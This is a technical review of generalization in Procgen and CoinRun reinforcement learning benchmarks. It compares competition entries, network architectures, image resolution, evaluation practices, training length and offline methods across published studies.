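A competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, tested many methods on 200 levels under identical conditions. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) reports that 545 people registered and submitted 4,805 entries. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents, and the organizers ran it, giving each agent 8M timesteps and at most two hours on one GPU.

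In the final evaluation, the organizers tested the ten best teams on the sixteen public games and four that no entrant had seen. They trained each team's agents both on 200 levels per game and on unlimited levels, then tested them on 1,000 randomly sampled levels. They repeated this three times and kept the best result, so all the scores are slightly inflated. The table shows mean normalized returns for six of the teams and the organizers' PPO baseline, with ranks in brackets.

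| Entry | Trained on 200 levels | Trained on unlimited levels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.608 (1) | 0.768 (1) | 0.16 |
| MSRL | 0.529 (2) | 0.670 (7) | 0.14 |
| ttom | 0.494 (4) | 0.639 (9) | 0.14 |
| Gamma | 0.490 (5) | 0.723 (3) | 0.23 |
| Joao Schapke | 0.445 (8) | 0.734 (2) | 0.29 |
| three_thirds | 0.369 (10) | 0.692 (6) | 0.32 |
| PPO baseline | 0.200 (11) | 0.370 (11) | 0.17 |

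The last column measures how much test performance fell when training was limited to 200 levels, and the drop was twice as large for some teams as for others. It isn't a generalization gap, because both scores come from new levels. João Schapke's agent came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL's rose from seventh to second. Teams could enter different code for the two tracks, so some of these changes in rank may reflect different agents.

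The two teams that lost the most, Schapke and three_thirds, both used algorithms that train repeatedly on stored play. This repetition might make 200 levels easier to memorize, but the evidence is weak, because another team, zero, also used such an algorithm and lost only 0.17.

TRI won both tracks with Phasic Policy Gradient, which extends PPO with a separate phase that further trains the network on play it has already collected. The team shifted the images by random amounts during that phase and rescaled the rewards. Mohanty and colleagues write that the top two teams in the 200-level track both used this algorithm, but their table lists MSRL, which came second, under PPO.

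MSRL's results partly contradict those from CoinRun. The team kept PPO and improved it greatly with an L2 penalty and careful tuning of the settings, but data augmentation, batch normalization and dropout did not help. A likely reason is the shorter training. At 8M timesteps, an agent gets 40,000 timesteps per level, compared with 512,000 or more in the CoinRun experiments, so it has much less time to overfit and is hurt more by techniques that slow learning. Almost every team reported large gains from tuning, which makes it hard to credit any one technique for a team's rank.

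### Recent results with 200 levels

More recent work has improved scores at 200 levels by changing the network and the input image. *Impoola* (Trumpp, Schäfftlein et al., 2025) averages each of IMPALA-CNN's final feature maps into a single number. ttom, an entrant in the 2020 competition, had reported gains from a similar change. After 25M training timesteps on 200 easy levels of each game, the largest Impoola network scored 17% higher on new levels than the largest IMPALA-CNN.

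Trumpp and colleagues compared Impoola with an IMPALA-CNN of equal width. In easy mode, IMPALA-CNN was only slightly behind on the training levels but fell further behind on new ones, so most of Impoola's advantage came from a smaller generalization gap. In hard mode, Impoola did better on both training and new levels.

The *Impoola* experiments departed from the original hard-mode protocol by using 1,000 levels and 100M timesteps, so their agents had twice as many levels and a quarter as many timesteps per level. The later resolution study by Trumpp and colleagues gives inconsistent level counts, with 500 in its description of the hard setting and 1,000 in its results. Readers can't safely compare "hard mode" scores across papers without checking both the level count and the number of timesteps.

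The resolution study, published in May 2026, examined whether Procgen's standard picture of 64 by 64 pixels is too coarse. At that size, it can be hard to tell which way the player's fish is facing in BigFish. The researchers rebuilt the games to draw the same scene at five sizes, from 48 to 112 pixels a side, without changing the field of view or the rules. They trained agents on 200 easy levels of each of the sixteen games, with five runs per setting.

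The widest Impoola network had a normalized gap of about 0.30 at 48 pixels and 0.23 at 112. Training scores changed little, so the gap narrowed mainly because the agents played new levels better. The best test score was 0.674, compared with 0.527 for the best IMPALA-CNN agent, which hardly benefited from higher resolution. Part of the reduction in the gap comes from raising the resolution from 48 pixels to the standard 64, so the gap narrows by less between 64 and 112.

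The largest improvements came in games with small or distant objects, like Dodgeball and StarPilot, and the smallest in games like CoinRun and Jumper, where obstacles are already clear in the standard image. When the resolution rose from 64 to 112 pixels in StarPilot, Impoola's actions also depended on a smaller part of the image. The share of pixels with little influence on its actions rose from about 0.72 to 0.82, and the influential pixels clustered around the player's ship, nearby enemies and projectiles. When projectiles are clearly visible, an agent has less need to rely on the background, which changes from level to level. This is consistent with the smaller gap, but a saliency analysis of one game can't establish the cause.

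Sharper images can improve agents' play without reducing overfitting. In hard-mode StarPilot, the researchers tested sizes up to 256 pixels. Training and test scores rose together until 224 pixels, and the gap was small throughout. Larger images also slow training, which takes about 2.7 times as long at 112 pixels as at 64.

### What one level count leaves open

A benchmark with 200 training levels cannot show whether a method's benefit would last if there were more levels. Suppose a new method raises the test score at 200 levels from 0.50 to 0.60. The agent may now learn as much from one level as it used to learn from two, so it would need half as many levels to reach any given score, whether it had 200 or 2,000 to train on. Or the method may only make memorization harder, in which case its benefit would fade as levels were added, and the method might even slow the agent down once there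 were thousands.

Comparing agents at a single level count can be misleading. In CoinRun, a benchmark fixed at 100 training levels would have shown no difference between IMPALA-CNN and Nature-CNN, although their test scores were 17.5 points apart with 4,000 levels.

The ranking of methods can also depend on the number of training levels. If Schapke and MSRL entered the same code in both tracks of the competition, their ranking reverses somewhere between 200 levels and an unlimited supply, so neither method generalizes better at every level count.

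Adding a condition with unlimited levels is an easy partial remedy for a fixed level count. *Impoola* did this, and its network also beat IMPALA-CNN with unlimited levels, so its advantage isn't confined to small training sets. In the resolution study, higher-resolution images helped less with unlimited levels than with 200. Trumpp and colleagues explain that an agent that has already met the full variety of levels has less to gain from seeing each one more clearly. Higher resolution therefore seems to make up partly for a shortage of levels, but testing only two conditions can't show how quickly the benefit shrinks between them.

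Compute is also less of an obstacle to a sweep over level counts than it was in 2020, at least in easy mode. Training one method on four level counts, with three runs in each of the sixteen games, would take 192 runs of about 3 GPU-hours each, or 576 GPU-hours. That is half the compute needed to test the method on 500 hard levels under the original protocol. The resolution study used more than 20,000 GPU-hours, on faster GPUs. Researchers with enough compute to try five picture sizes and three network widths could also vary the number of levels, even if only for their final method and its baseline.

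### Comparing the score with random play

In *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, a preprint from September 2026, the independent researcher Abhisek Keshari argues that every gap should be reported next to the random floor. This floor is the score of uniformly random play on the same levels, and it takes minutes to measure.

Keshari trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of eight games for 8M timesteps. Each game had six runs, three with IMPALA-CNN and three with a variant that combines features from several scales. Each trained agent then played 384 episodes on training levels and 384 on levels from a held-out set of 100. A random player played the same levels.

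Heist, where a level is worth 10 points or nothing, is the clearest example of why scores need to be compared with random play. Keshari trained some Heist agents for longer, up to 25M timesteps. They averaged 6.94 on the training levels and 3.00 on new ones, a gap of 3.94. Random play scored 3.54 on the training levels and 3.15 on the new ones. The agents had therefore learned to finish about twice as many training levels as a random player, but they finished only 30% of new levels, which is no measurable improvement over random play.

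The same agents show that a smaller gap can be misleading evidence of better generalization. In Heist, the multiscale network's gap was 3.41 and IMPALA-CNN's was 4.47, a statistically significant difference. But the two networks scored about 3.3 and 2.7 on new levels, and neither score was distinguishable from random play. About a third of the difference in gaps came from the multiscale network's lower training score.

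The score from random play also helps to interpret a gap near zero. In CoinRun, Keshari's agents had a gap of only 0.02 points after 8M timesteps on 200 levels. They finished about 57% of both training and new levels, while random play finished 33% of new levels, so the agents had learned something useful but had not yet started to memorize the training levels.

Random play usually scores lower than R_min, the score of a policy trained without seeing the game. In easy-mode CoinRun, R_min is 5 and random play scores 3.28 on new levels, a normalized return of −0.34. In Dodgeball, Keshari's agents clearly beat random play on new levels, but their normalized return was −0.02, so they did no better than a policy trained without seeing the game.

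### How the agent picks its actions

At test time, agents commonly either sample an action from the policy's probabilities, as they do in training, or always take the most probable action. The two methods give nearly the same play when one action has almost all the probability, but can give very different play otherwise. Keshari tested the same trained agents both ways. All scores below are raw returns after 8M timesteps, averaged over six runs, and the first three columns are for new levels.

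| Game | Random play | Actions drawn at random by probability | Most probable action | Gap, drawn actions | Gap, most probable action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarPilot | 1.67 | 18.35 | 17.89 | −0.23 | −1.26 |
| FruitBot | −2.66 | 22.89 | 25.79 | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| BigFish | 0.84 | 2.82 | 3.19 | 1.58 | 1.43 |
| CoinRun | 3.28 | 5.72 | 3.57 | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Miner | 1.17 | 5.93 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.61 |
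| Dodgeball | 0.47 | 1.09 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 0.46 |
| BossFight | 0.09 | 1.36 | 2.28 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Heist | 3.15 | 2.88 | 0.45 | 1.54 | 0.71 |

In Miner, the agents scored five times as much as random play on new levels when they sampled their actions, but only about half as much as random play when they always took the most probable one. This held in all six runs. Taking the most probable action also reduced the generalization gap from 1.55 to 0.61, but the agents then scored only 1.21 on their training levels, about the same as random play, so the smaller gap is not a sign of better generalization.

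No fixed correction converts between scores from sampled actions and scores from the most probable action, because always taking the most probable action works better in some games, including FruitBot. It fails in Miner and Heist, most likely because an agent that always makes the same choice in the same position can get stuck, for example by repeatedly walking into the same wall. Team Gamma had this problem in the 2020 competition. According to Mohanty and colleagues, the team also found that sampling made its agent too erratic on new levels and led to early deaths. The team therefore sharpened the probabilities before sampling, and scores improved in every game.

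Keshari also tested whether duplicate actions could explain the below-random scores. Many of Procgen's 15 actions do the same thing. In Miner, three move left and three move right, so an agent that strongly prefers going left may split that probability across three actions, leaving a different action as the most probable. Keshari added up the probabilities of equivalent actions before choosing the top one, and the Miner and Heist agents still scored below random play. This makes getting stuck the more plausible cause, though the method for identifying equivalent actions was imperfect.

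Equivalent actions also complicate a common check on training. Researchers often monitor a policy's entropy, which measures how widely it spreads probability over actions, and take high entropy as a sign that the agent hasn't settled on a way to play. Policies in six of the eight games had suspiciously high entropy after 8M timesteps, by the cutoffs Keshari chose. But between 32% and 66% of the entropy came from spreading probability over actions with identical effects, and the Miner agents played far better than chance even though this check would flag them.

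The choice of test levels also adds noise. By default, Procgen picks a different selection of held-out levels each time a researcher tests an agent. When Keshari compared the two networks' scores on three different selections of new Heist levels, the p-value ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant at the usual threshold of 0.05 depended on the selection.

### An audit of twelve codebases

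Keshari read the released evaluation code of twelve Procgen projects from 2019 to 2025, including the original benchmark and *Impoola*. Eleven of them test agents on held-out levels, and all eleven sample their PPO-type agents' actions from the policy's probability distribution. In nine of these, the sampling comes from a default setting or from reusing the code that collects training data, and no line of the evaluation code chooses it explicitly.

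Published Procgen scores are therefore more consistent on this point than they might have been, largely by accident. The collapse in Miner is a risk mainly for someone who tests an agent by always taking its most probable action and then compares the score with older results. The missing random floor is a more widespread problem because it affects how readers interpret a score regardless of how the agent picks its actions.

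Six of the projects also report a running average of recent test episodes, collected while the agent is still training. This average combines results from several versions of the policy, so it is not an exact score for any one of them. These projects measure the training score the same way, so the two scores are still comparable when calculating the gap. Keshari did not measure how much the averaging changes the results, and does not claim that any published number is wrong. Papers may also have used unreleased evaluation code.

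The experiments cover only half of the Procgen games, with one learning algorithm and few repeats, and Keshari wrote the analysis plan after seeing a first round of results. Six runs were too few to tell whether the agents beat random play in BigFish and BossFight. The agents were also weak. Their average normalized return on new levels was 0.19 after 8M timesteps, about the same as the 0.20 that the competition's PPO baseline reached with equally little training, and far below the 0.5 to 0.7 in the resolution study. Better-trained agents usually favor one action more strongly, so the way they choose actions should matter less. In StarPilot, where the policies were the least spread out, the two ways of choosing actions gave about the same score.

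Undertraining is a less convincing explanation for Heist. Tripling the training length, along with changing the number of parallel games, raised the score on training levels from 4.42 to 6.94 but left the score on new levels at about 3. The original benchmark's agents did no better with the full 25M timesteps and the standard settings. Keshari reads their easy-mode curve for new levels as ending near 2.

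## Network size and training length at different level counts

In CoinRun, a better network can greatly reduce the number of training levels an agent needs. Agents with Nature-CNN needed 16,000 levels to finish 87.6% of new ones, while agents with IMPALA-CNN reached that score with between 1,000 and 2,000. With only 100 training levels, though, the two networks finished nearly the same share of new levels, 66.8% and 66.6%. The benefit of a better network therefore depends on the number of training levels, and it may also depend on training time, because an agent that trains longer on the same levels repeats each one more often.

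### Exchanging levels for a better network

The table shows how many training levels IMPALA-CNN needed to match each Nature-CNN score, estimated from the CoinRun scores published by Cobbe and colleagues. For level counts between those they tested, we assume that IMPALA-CNN's score rose steadily with each doubling of the number of levels.

| Nature-CNN's levels | Its test score | Levels IMPALA-CNN needed for that score | Ratio |
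|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.8 | About 100 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 72.5 | About 200 | 5 |
| 4,000 | 78.4 | About 400 | 10 |
| 16,000 | 87.6 | About 1,400 | 12 |
| Unbounded | 90.0 | About 1,800 | None |

The figures of 200 and 400 are the least certain because the researchers tested no level counts between 100 and 500. The last row has no ratio because more levels no longer improved Nature-CNN's score. IMPALA-CNN scored 90.9 with 2,000 levels, at least as high as Nature-CNN with unlimited levels, and 95.9 with 4,000.

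With 100 training levels, the better network did not improve generalization. Agents using either network finished more than 99% of the training levels, so they had little left to gain by learning skills that work on other levels.

IMPALA-CNN is much deeper than Nature-CNN and overfits less at every level count above 100, but the two networks are almost the same size. Song and colleagues count about 600,000 parameters in Nature-CNN and 622,000 in IMPALA-CNN, a difference of 4%. The table therefore compares two designs and provides very little evidence for or against the common expectation from statistics that a model with more adjustable parameters overfits more because it can fit more of the chance features of its training data.

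Cobbe and colleagues also tried a larger version, IMPALA-Large, which has five blocks of layers instead of three and twice as many channels (filter outputs) in each layer. It did even better, both with 500 levels and with the unbounded set, but networks larger than that gave smaller additional gains and took much longer to train.

IMPALA-Large has 823,000 parameters, only about a third more than IMPALA-CNN, but far more of them are in its convolutional layers. Each block halves the image's width and height, so the five blocks in IMPALA-Large leave a 2 by 2 grid, while the three in IMPALA-CNN leave an 8 by 8 grid. The next layer is linear and connects every value in the grid to 256 outputs, so it is about an eighth as large in IMPALA-Large. By a layer-by-layer count, the convolutional layers hold about 16% of the parameters in IMPALA-CNN and 92% in IMPALA-Large. The two networks therefore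 differ in design as well as size, and their total parameter counts describe the difference poorly.

### Do extra parameters encourage memorization?

Song and colleagues studied this question with a control problem simple enough for a linear policy, which multiplies the observation by a matrix to get the action. The observation consisted of 100 numbers that encoded the situation the same way in every level and 1,000 numbers that encoded it differently in each level. A policy could use either part to do well in training, but only the first part helped on new levels.

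The researchers then added more linear layers to the policy. The product of several matrices is still one matrix, so the extra layers did not let the network represent any new functions. But the generalization gap shrank as they added layers, and also as they made the layers wider. They attribute this to implicit regularization, a tendency of training to find simpler solutions among the many that fit the training data. The result is evidence against the claim that extra parameters always increase overfitting.

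They also tested memorization directly, using pictures that a random network generated from the state of a control problem. Each level had its own random network and the pictures had nothing in common between levels, so an agent could only succeed by memorizing. Nature-CNN could memorize 30 such levels but not 50. IMPALA-CNN memorized 2 but not 5, and IMPALA-Large, which has the most parameters of the three, could not memorize even 2.

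These limits apply only to that artificial task. IMPALA-CNN had no trouble with 100 CoinRun levels, and in Zhang and colleagues' mazes, networks with more parameters memorized more. The ranking of the three networks may be more informative, because it was reversed on new levels, both in CoinRun and in a version of the artificial task where agents could generalize.

Song and colleagues then trained 16 networks, most of them designed for classifying photographs, on 100 levels of CoinRun, where a coin is worth 10 points. Thirteen scored 10.0 on the training levels and the other three scored 9.0, but the test scores ranged from 2.5 to 6.5. Network size predicted the test scores poorly. VGG-16, one of the largest image classifiers in common use, scored 3.0 on new levels, while MobileNet, designed to be small enough for phones, scored 5.5. Three versions of the same design with 50, 101 and 152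 layers scored 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5.

The comparison is rough because the researchers rounded scores to the nearest half point and gave some networks 32 by 32 pixel images and others 224 by 224. But the test scores vary enough to show that a network's design can matter even with 100 levels. The tie between Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN at that level count is probably specific to those two networks.

Another CoinRun experiment used fully connected networks, which treat the image as one long list of numbers. Wider or deeper networks scored higher. The agents trained on unlimited levels, so the result shows that bigger networks learned the game better, but it doesn't show whether they would overfit more to a small set of levels.

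### Wider networks in Procgen

The Procgen study tested network size more cleanly. Cobbe and colleagues kept the IMPALA-CNN design and multiplied the channels in every convolutional layer by 1, 2 or 4. They trained each version on 500 hard-mode levels and on the full distribution, with three runs per condition, and lowered the learning rate for the wider versions. Wider networks did better on new levels in both conditions. The improvement was fairly consistent across the sixteen games, though some benefited more than others.

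Nature-CNN almost completely failed to train on Procgen. In the original CoinRun, it had finished at least 88% of its training levels at every set size, so a network that is adequate for one simple game can be too weak for a more varied suite. Because of this failure, the Procgen results provide no meaningful way to convert between Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN performance.

According to Cobbe and colleagues, multiplying the channels by k multiplies the parameters by about k². This is true of the convolutional layers, where each layer's inputs and outputs both grow. But the linear layer, which starts out with most of the parameters, grows only in proportion to k if it keeps its 256 outputs. Trumpp and colleagues count 626,256 parameters in the standard network and 1,441,680 in the double-width one, which is 2.3 times as many instead of 4. The same arithmetic gives about 3.65 million for the quadruple-width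 network, which is 5.8 times as many as in the standard network instead of 16. The experiment therefore covered a narrower range of network sizes than k² scaling would give.

Wider networks also did better when agents trained on the full distribution, where they had no fixed set of levels to memorize, so some of the benefit at 500 levels must come from learning the game better in general. Researchers would need to test at least one or two more level counts to find out whether a wider network's advantage grows with the number of levels, as IMPALA-CNN's advantage did in CoinRun.

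### A scale-up with several changes at once

The largest reported improvement from scaling at 200 levels is in Jesson and Jiang's *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale* (2024). They started from VSOP, a learning algorithm that randomly switches off parts of the network so that the agent explores where it is uncertain. They gave the agent the last 8 frames instead of one and used convolutions that also slide over time. Then they doubled the channels and raised the number of frames to 16. On new levels in easy mode, the average shortfall from a perfect normalized score fell from 0.58 to 0.36.

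It's unclear how much of this came from the size of the network. The second step changed the number of frames as well as the number of channels, and Jesson and Jiang acknowledge that they couldn't study the two separately. To fit the larger network into memory, they also used smaller batches, fewer passes over the data and a lower learning rate. They report only test scores, which don't show whether the generalization gap shrank or grew.

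The extra frames and the new convolutions did not help PPO, and in some games they made it worse. Jesson and Jiang suggest that PPO explores too little and so keeps collecting similar experience, which larger networks are more prone to memorize. Their experiment doesn't test this hypothesis very well because their PPO agents never got the doubled channels, which did help PPO in the Procgen study.

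### A smaller network that generalizes better

Impoola separates the effect of network design from that of network size more clearly than any of the experiments above. It began with a bug in an experiment by Trumpp and colleagues, who were removing weights from IMPALA-CNN to see how few it needed. The bug shrank only the linear layer, to a tiny fraction of its size, yet the agent still played well.

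Impoola achieves a similar reduction by design, averaging each channel's grid into a single number before the linear layer. At double width, that layer receives 64 numbers instead of 4,096. The convolutional layers are unchanged, but the total falls from 1,441,680 parameters to 409,488. Yet the smaller network did better on new levels. In the comparison of the largest versions, Impoola scored 17% higher with 35% fewer parameters.

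Averaging removes a million parameters, but it also discards information about where things are on the screen. Either change could explain the reduced overfitting, and only the first would support the old expectation. When Trumpp and colleagues shifted the fish within the picture in BigFish, the agent's action probabilities changed a great deal with IMPALA-CNN and much less with Impoola. An agent that reacts to an enemy in the same way wherever the enemy appears has less to relearn on a new level.

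One variant averaged each grid down to 2 by 2 cells, which kept rough information about position. It beat IMPALA-CNN in games where the player moves around the screen, but by less than Impoola did. In games where the picture stays centered on the player, it only matched IMPALA-CNN, which did better than Impoola in CoinRun and Ninja, especially early in training. These results suggest that performance depends on information about position as well as the number of weights.

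The later resolution study suggests that the weights are the more likely cause. Trumpp and colleagues found that IMPALA-CNN also improved when they gave its linear layer fewer outputs, which doesn't remove position information in the same way. Higher-resolution images give IMPALA-CNN a larger grid, so the linear layer of the double-width network grows more than fivefold between 48 and 112 pixels. Over that range, training scores rose slightly while test scores fell. The change in the images could also have lowered test scores, but Impoola improved on the same images.

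Parameters in the linear layer seem to hurt generalization more than parameters in the convolutional layers do. Widening the convolutional layers has generally improved test scores, but these studies only used networks with up to a few million parameters, so they don't show whether this holds for networks a hundred times larger.

### How often an agent repeats each level

When all agents train for the same number of timesteps, those with more levels repeat each one less often. The CoinRun agent with unlimited levels encountered about 2 million of them, so its average episode lasted about 128 timesteps. At that episode length, an agent plays each level about 20,000 times with 100 levels and about 125 times with 16,000. These counts are slightly lower than the earlier estimate, which used OpenAI's rounder figure of 100 timesteps per episode.

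Agents trained on more levels also go longer between visits to each one. PPO collected experience from 256 copies of the game for 256 timesteps before each round of updates, or about 500 episodes in total. With 100 training levels, a given level appeared about five times in every batch. With 16,000, it appeared in roughly one batch out of 30, and the network changed many times between appearances, which gave the agent more time to forget the level.

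Comparing agents at equal visits per level would mostly measure differences in how long they had trained. An agent with 100 levels reaches 125 visits per level after only about 1.6M timesteps, when it has barely begun to learn the game.

A better approach is to track the test score throughout training and take its highest point. If repetition were the main cause of poor scores with few levels, an agent trained on few levels should score well earlier in training, before it had repeated them many times. The long CoinRun run on 500 levels showed only a slight early peak, so in that game variety probably accounts for most of the benefit of extra levels.

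The same kind of check may exist for every game in Procgen. Cobbe and colleagues plotted the test score over all 200M timesteps for each training set in their sweep, from 100 to 100,000 levels. The curves show how the score changes with both training length and level count, but they cover only one network, and the researchers did not publish the underlying numbers.

### Falling and stalling test scores

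Longer training can lower the test score, leave it unchanged or raise it. A drop is the clearest sign of a problem, and the known drops occurred with few training levels. The test score dropped slightly after 200M timesteps with 500 CoinRun levels, and it ended below that of a random policy with 50 Procgen mazes.

Stalls look more common. In Sonic, joint training stopped improving the fine-tuned score after about 50M timesteps, and Keshari's agents in Heist stayed at about 3 points on new levels when training went from 8M to as much as 25M timesteps. In both cases the training score kept rising, so the gap widened even though the extra training neither helped nor hurt the agents on new levels.

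The point at which test scores stop improving depends on the network. Trumpp and colleagues trained IMPALA-CNN and Impoola on 1,000 hard-mode levels for 100M timesteps. In games where the view follows the player, IMPALA-CNN's test scores levelled off early and Impoola's ended higher. IMPALA-CNN had an early advantage from information about where things are on the screen, but that advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The researchers think this information becomes a drawback in long training. If they're right, which network scores higher can depend on how long they are trained.

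With enough levels, agents can keep improving over long training runs. For example, CoinRun-Platforms agents trained on unlimited levels were still improving after 2B timesteps.

### Stagnation with unlimited levels

A test score can also stall or fall for reasons unrelated to a limited set of levels. Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, trace one kind of stagnation to PPO changing the policy too much after each batch of play. Each batch gives only a noisy estimate of which changes would improve the policy, so overly large updates make the policy jump around near a good solution without settling on it.

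They demonstrated this with a simulated walking task involving 512 different robot bodies. When they limited the policy's changes only weakly, the agents stopped improving at a low success rate, although their policies were still changing a lot. When they tightened the limit partway through training, the agents immediately resumed learning and reached the same success rate as agents that had trained with the tighter limit, so the network had evidently not lost its ability to learn. Loosening the limit again brought the success rate back down. Adjusting the learning rate could not make up for a limit that was too weak.

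Running more copies of the game in parallel helps because each batch contains more data, which makes its estimate less noisy, and because the policy changes less for a given amount of play. Beukman and colleagues tried this in Kinetix, which generates an enormous variety of two-dimensional physics puzzles. With the standard setup of about 2,000 copies, the agents stopped improving in fewer than 10 billion timesteps and then got worse. With more than a million copies, spread over 128 GPUs, the agents kept improving for up to a trillion timesteps.

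In Kinetix, nearly every copy runs a different puzzle, so memorizing a small fixed set can't explain the decline. The training method favored puzzles the agent solved about half the time, while the test puzzles were a random sample, and this mismatch might have contributed. But running more copies delayed or prevented the decline under the same selection method, so noisy updates are the better explanation.

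A falling test score can therefore come from overfitting or from updates that are too large for the noise. The training score helps tell them apart, because it should hold steady or rise with overfitting but fall when the updates are too large.

This may matter for level-count sweeps, which use the same PPO settings for every training set. A batch of 500 episodes covers a set of 100 levels several times but only about 3% of a set of 16,000, so it represents the larger set less well. Some of the shortfall with very large sets could come from noisier updates, and running more copies of the game might reduce it. Nobody seems to have checked this in CoinRun or Procgen. Beukman and colleagues did not vary the number of levels, and they analyzed only tasks with frequent rewards, which leaves out games like Maze, where the only reward comes at the end.

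Their results also complicate comparisons between training lengths. The best update size for PPO shrank as the training budget grew, so the same settings can't suit 25M and 2B timesteps equally well. An agent that stalls in a long run may have learned all it can from its levels, or it may be using settings chosen for a short run.

### Untested combinations

The experiments on size, length and level count each cover part of the picture:

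| Experiment | Networks | Training levels | Training length |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun sweep | Nature-CNN and IMPALA-CNN | Eight set sizes and unlimited | 256M |
| CoinRun network comparison | The same two and IMPALA-Large | 500 and unlimited | Followed during training |
| Procgen sweep | IMPALA-CNN | 100 to 100,000 | Followed up to 200M |
| Procgen scaling | Nature-CNN and three widths of IMPALA-CNN | 500 and unlimited | Followed up to 200M |
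| Resolution study, easy mode | Three widths each of IMPALA-CNN and Impoola | 200, and unlimited at one width | 25M |
| XLand | Two sizes of Transformer | Two pools of tasks | 25B |

None of these studies combines several network sizes with several limited sets of levels and several training lengths. The most informative missing experiment is to train a very wide network for a long time on 100 or 200 levels, where large networks should overfit most if they are prone to it. Another is to train the same network on 10,000 levels for billions of timesteps, where its extra capacity should be most useful.

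Such a grid would take a lot of compute but is feasible. Testing each agent at regular intervals during one long run would cover all the shorter training lengths. Three widths and four level counts, with three runs of each combination in each of the sixteen games, make 576 runs. In easy mode, at 100M timesteps per run, these would take roughly 7,000 GPU-hours at the original benchmark's speed, not counting the extra compute for the wider networks. Trumpp and colleagues used more than 20,000 GPU-hours for the resolution study.

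## Number of levels in recorded training data

When an agent learns by playing, it repeats each level less often if it has more levels, and its skill determines which parts of a level it sees. A researcher can control both with offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent trains on a fixed set of recordings and doesn't play the game until the test. The researcher can record a million timesteps on 200 levels or on 10,000, and the agent learns from only those timesteps, regardless of its skill.

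Such experiments suggest that adding levels narrows the generalization gap and that adding recordings of the same levels does not. This evidence is weaker than it looks, mainly because the player who made the recordings also learned on some set of levels.

### Learning from recordings

Behavioral cloning is supervised learning. The network receives a recorded picture and learns to predict the action the player took, ignoring the rewards.

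Other methods use the rewards to estimate Q-values, the returns an agent can expect if it takes a certain action now and then continues with its policy. The network may overrate an action that never appears in the recordings. An agent that plays for itself would discover the error by trying the action, but an offline agent can't. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) therefore adds a penalty that lowers the estimates for unrecorded actions. Implicit Q-learning (IQL) estimates how good the best recorded actions were and avoids evaluating any others. Batch-constrained Q-learning (BCQ) restricts the agent to actions that the recorded player could plausibly have taken.

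A decision transformer models play as a sequence, as a language model does with text. It predicts the next action from recent pictures, recent actions, and the return still to be earned. At test time, the researcher sets this return very high. A behavioral cloning transformer works the same way but does not receive the return.

### The Procgen recordings

Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared these six methods in all sixteen Procgen games. They trained PPO agents on 200 easy levels of each game for 25M timesteps, the benchmark's usual protocol. To build the "expert" dataset, they recorded 1M timesteps per game of a fully trained agent playing its training levels.

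Half of the mixed dataset came from the expert agent and half from an earlier version of it that scored half as much, so the average return was about three-quarters of the expert's.

The researchers recorded the training data on levels 0 to 199, used levels 200 to 249 to choose settings such as the learning rate, and tested the agents on levels from 250 upward without further training. They trained each method five times on the expert data and three times on the mixed data, and scored every agent over 100 episodes.

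The next table shows raw scores for eight of the games with expert data. Each cell gives the training score, then the test score.

| Game | Recorded PPO play | Behavioral cloning | Decision transformer | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climber | 8.53 | 8.27 / 4.91 | 7.98 / 3.58 | 1.89 / 0.98 | 5.22 / 2.33 |
| Heist | 7.97 | 7.78 / 2.42 | 7.32 / 1.78 | 3.74 / 0.44 | 5.02 / 0.58 |
| Maze | 9.22 | 9.00 / 4.46 | 8.74 / 3.88 | 7.34 / 3.04 | 7.48 / 2.68 |
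| Miner | 12.46 | 12.36 / 7.85 | 11.42 / 1.47 | 6.98 / 2.21 | 8.48 / 1.66 |
| BigFish | 14.01 | 10.94 / 4.38 | 10.35 / 2.37 | 9.02 / 4.10 | 8.19 / 4.85 |
| BossFight | 8.10 | 7.16 / 5.87 | 1.01 / 0.52 | 8.57 / 8.13 | 8.45 / 7.62 |
| FruitBot | 29.81 | 27.35 / 21.18 | 23.50 / 13.56 | 19.42 / 16.99 | 27.51 / 25.22 |
| StarPilot | 27.69 | 20.91 / 17.69 | 14.39 / 10.72 | 26.36 / 22.42 | 24.11 / 22.88 |

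Averaged over the sixteen games, every offline method scored below PPO on both training and new levels. The comparison isn't quite even, because PPO learned from 25M timesteps of its own play, while the offline agents learned from 1M timesteps of another agent's play.

Some low test scores in the table reflect poor performance on the training levels rather than a failure to generalize. In Climber, CQL scored only 1.89 on its training levels, so it had little skill to carry over. The decision transformer did fail to generalize in Miner, where it scored 11.42 on its training levels and 1.47 on new ones, barely above the 1.17 that Keshari measured for random play.

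The transformer may have collapsed partly because it takes several past timesteps as input, which could help it identify a training level and reproduce what the player did there. Zisselman and colleagues found that memory increased overfitting in Procgen's Maze. But the transformers also differ from behavioral cloning in other ways, and they failed even on the training levels of BossFight, so memory can't explain all of their poor results.

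In Heist, all six methods scored below 3.15, the average score of Keshari's random player on new levels. The Q-learning methods scored 0.44 to 0.58, about as low as Keshari's PPO agents when those agents always took their most probable action. Q-learning agents usually take the action with the highest estimated value, so they may also be getting stuck in front of the same wall.

### Does behavioral cloning generalize best?

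Mediratta and colleagues conclude that behavioral cloning is the strongest offline method on new levels, which is true on average. With expert data, it had the highest test score in twelve of the sixteen games. The second-best method came within a quarter of a point in eight of those, and behavioral cloning led clearly only in the other four: CaveFlyer, Climber, Heist and Miner. Its main advantage is that it never failed as badly as the transformers did in BossFight or CQL did in Climber.

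The exceptions are BigFish, BossFight, FruitBot and StarPilot, where a Q-learning method did best. In FruitBot, IQL and behavioral cloning had almost the same training score, but IQL lost 2.3 points on new levels while behavioral cloning lost 6.2. In BigFish, IQL had a lower training score than behavioral cloning but a higher test score.

In these four games the player mostly chases or dodges moving objects, and rewards come often. The recorded rewards may therefore help show which positions are safe or dangerous, and behavioral cloning doesn't use them. Frequent rewards can't be the whole reason, because Miner also rewards the player along the way and behavioral cloning won there easily.

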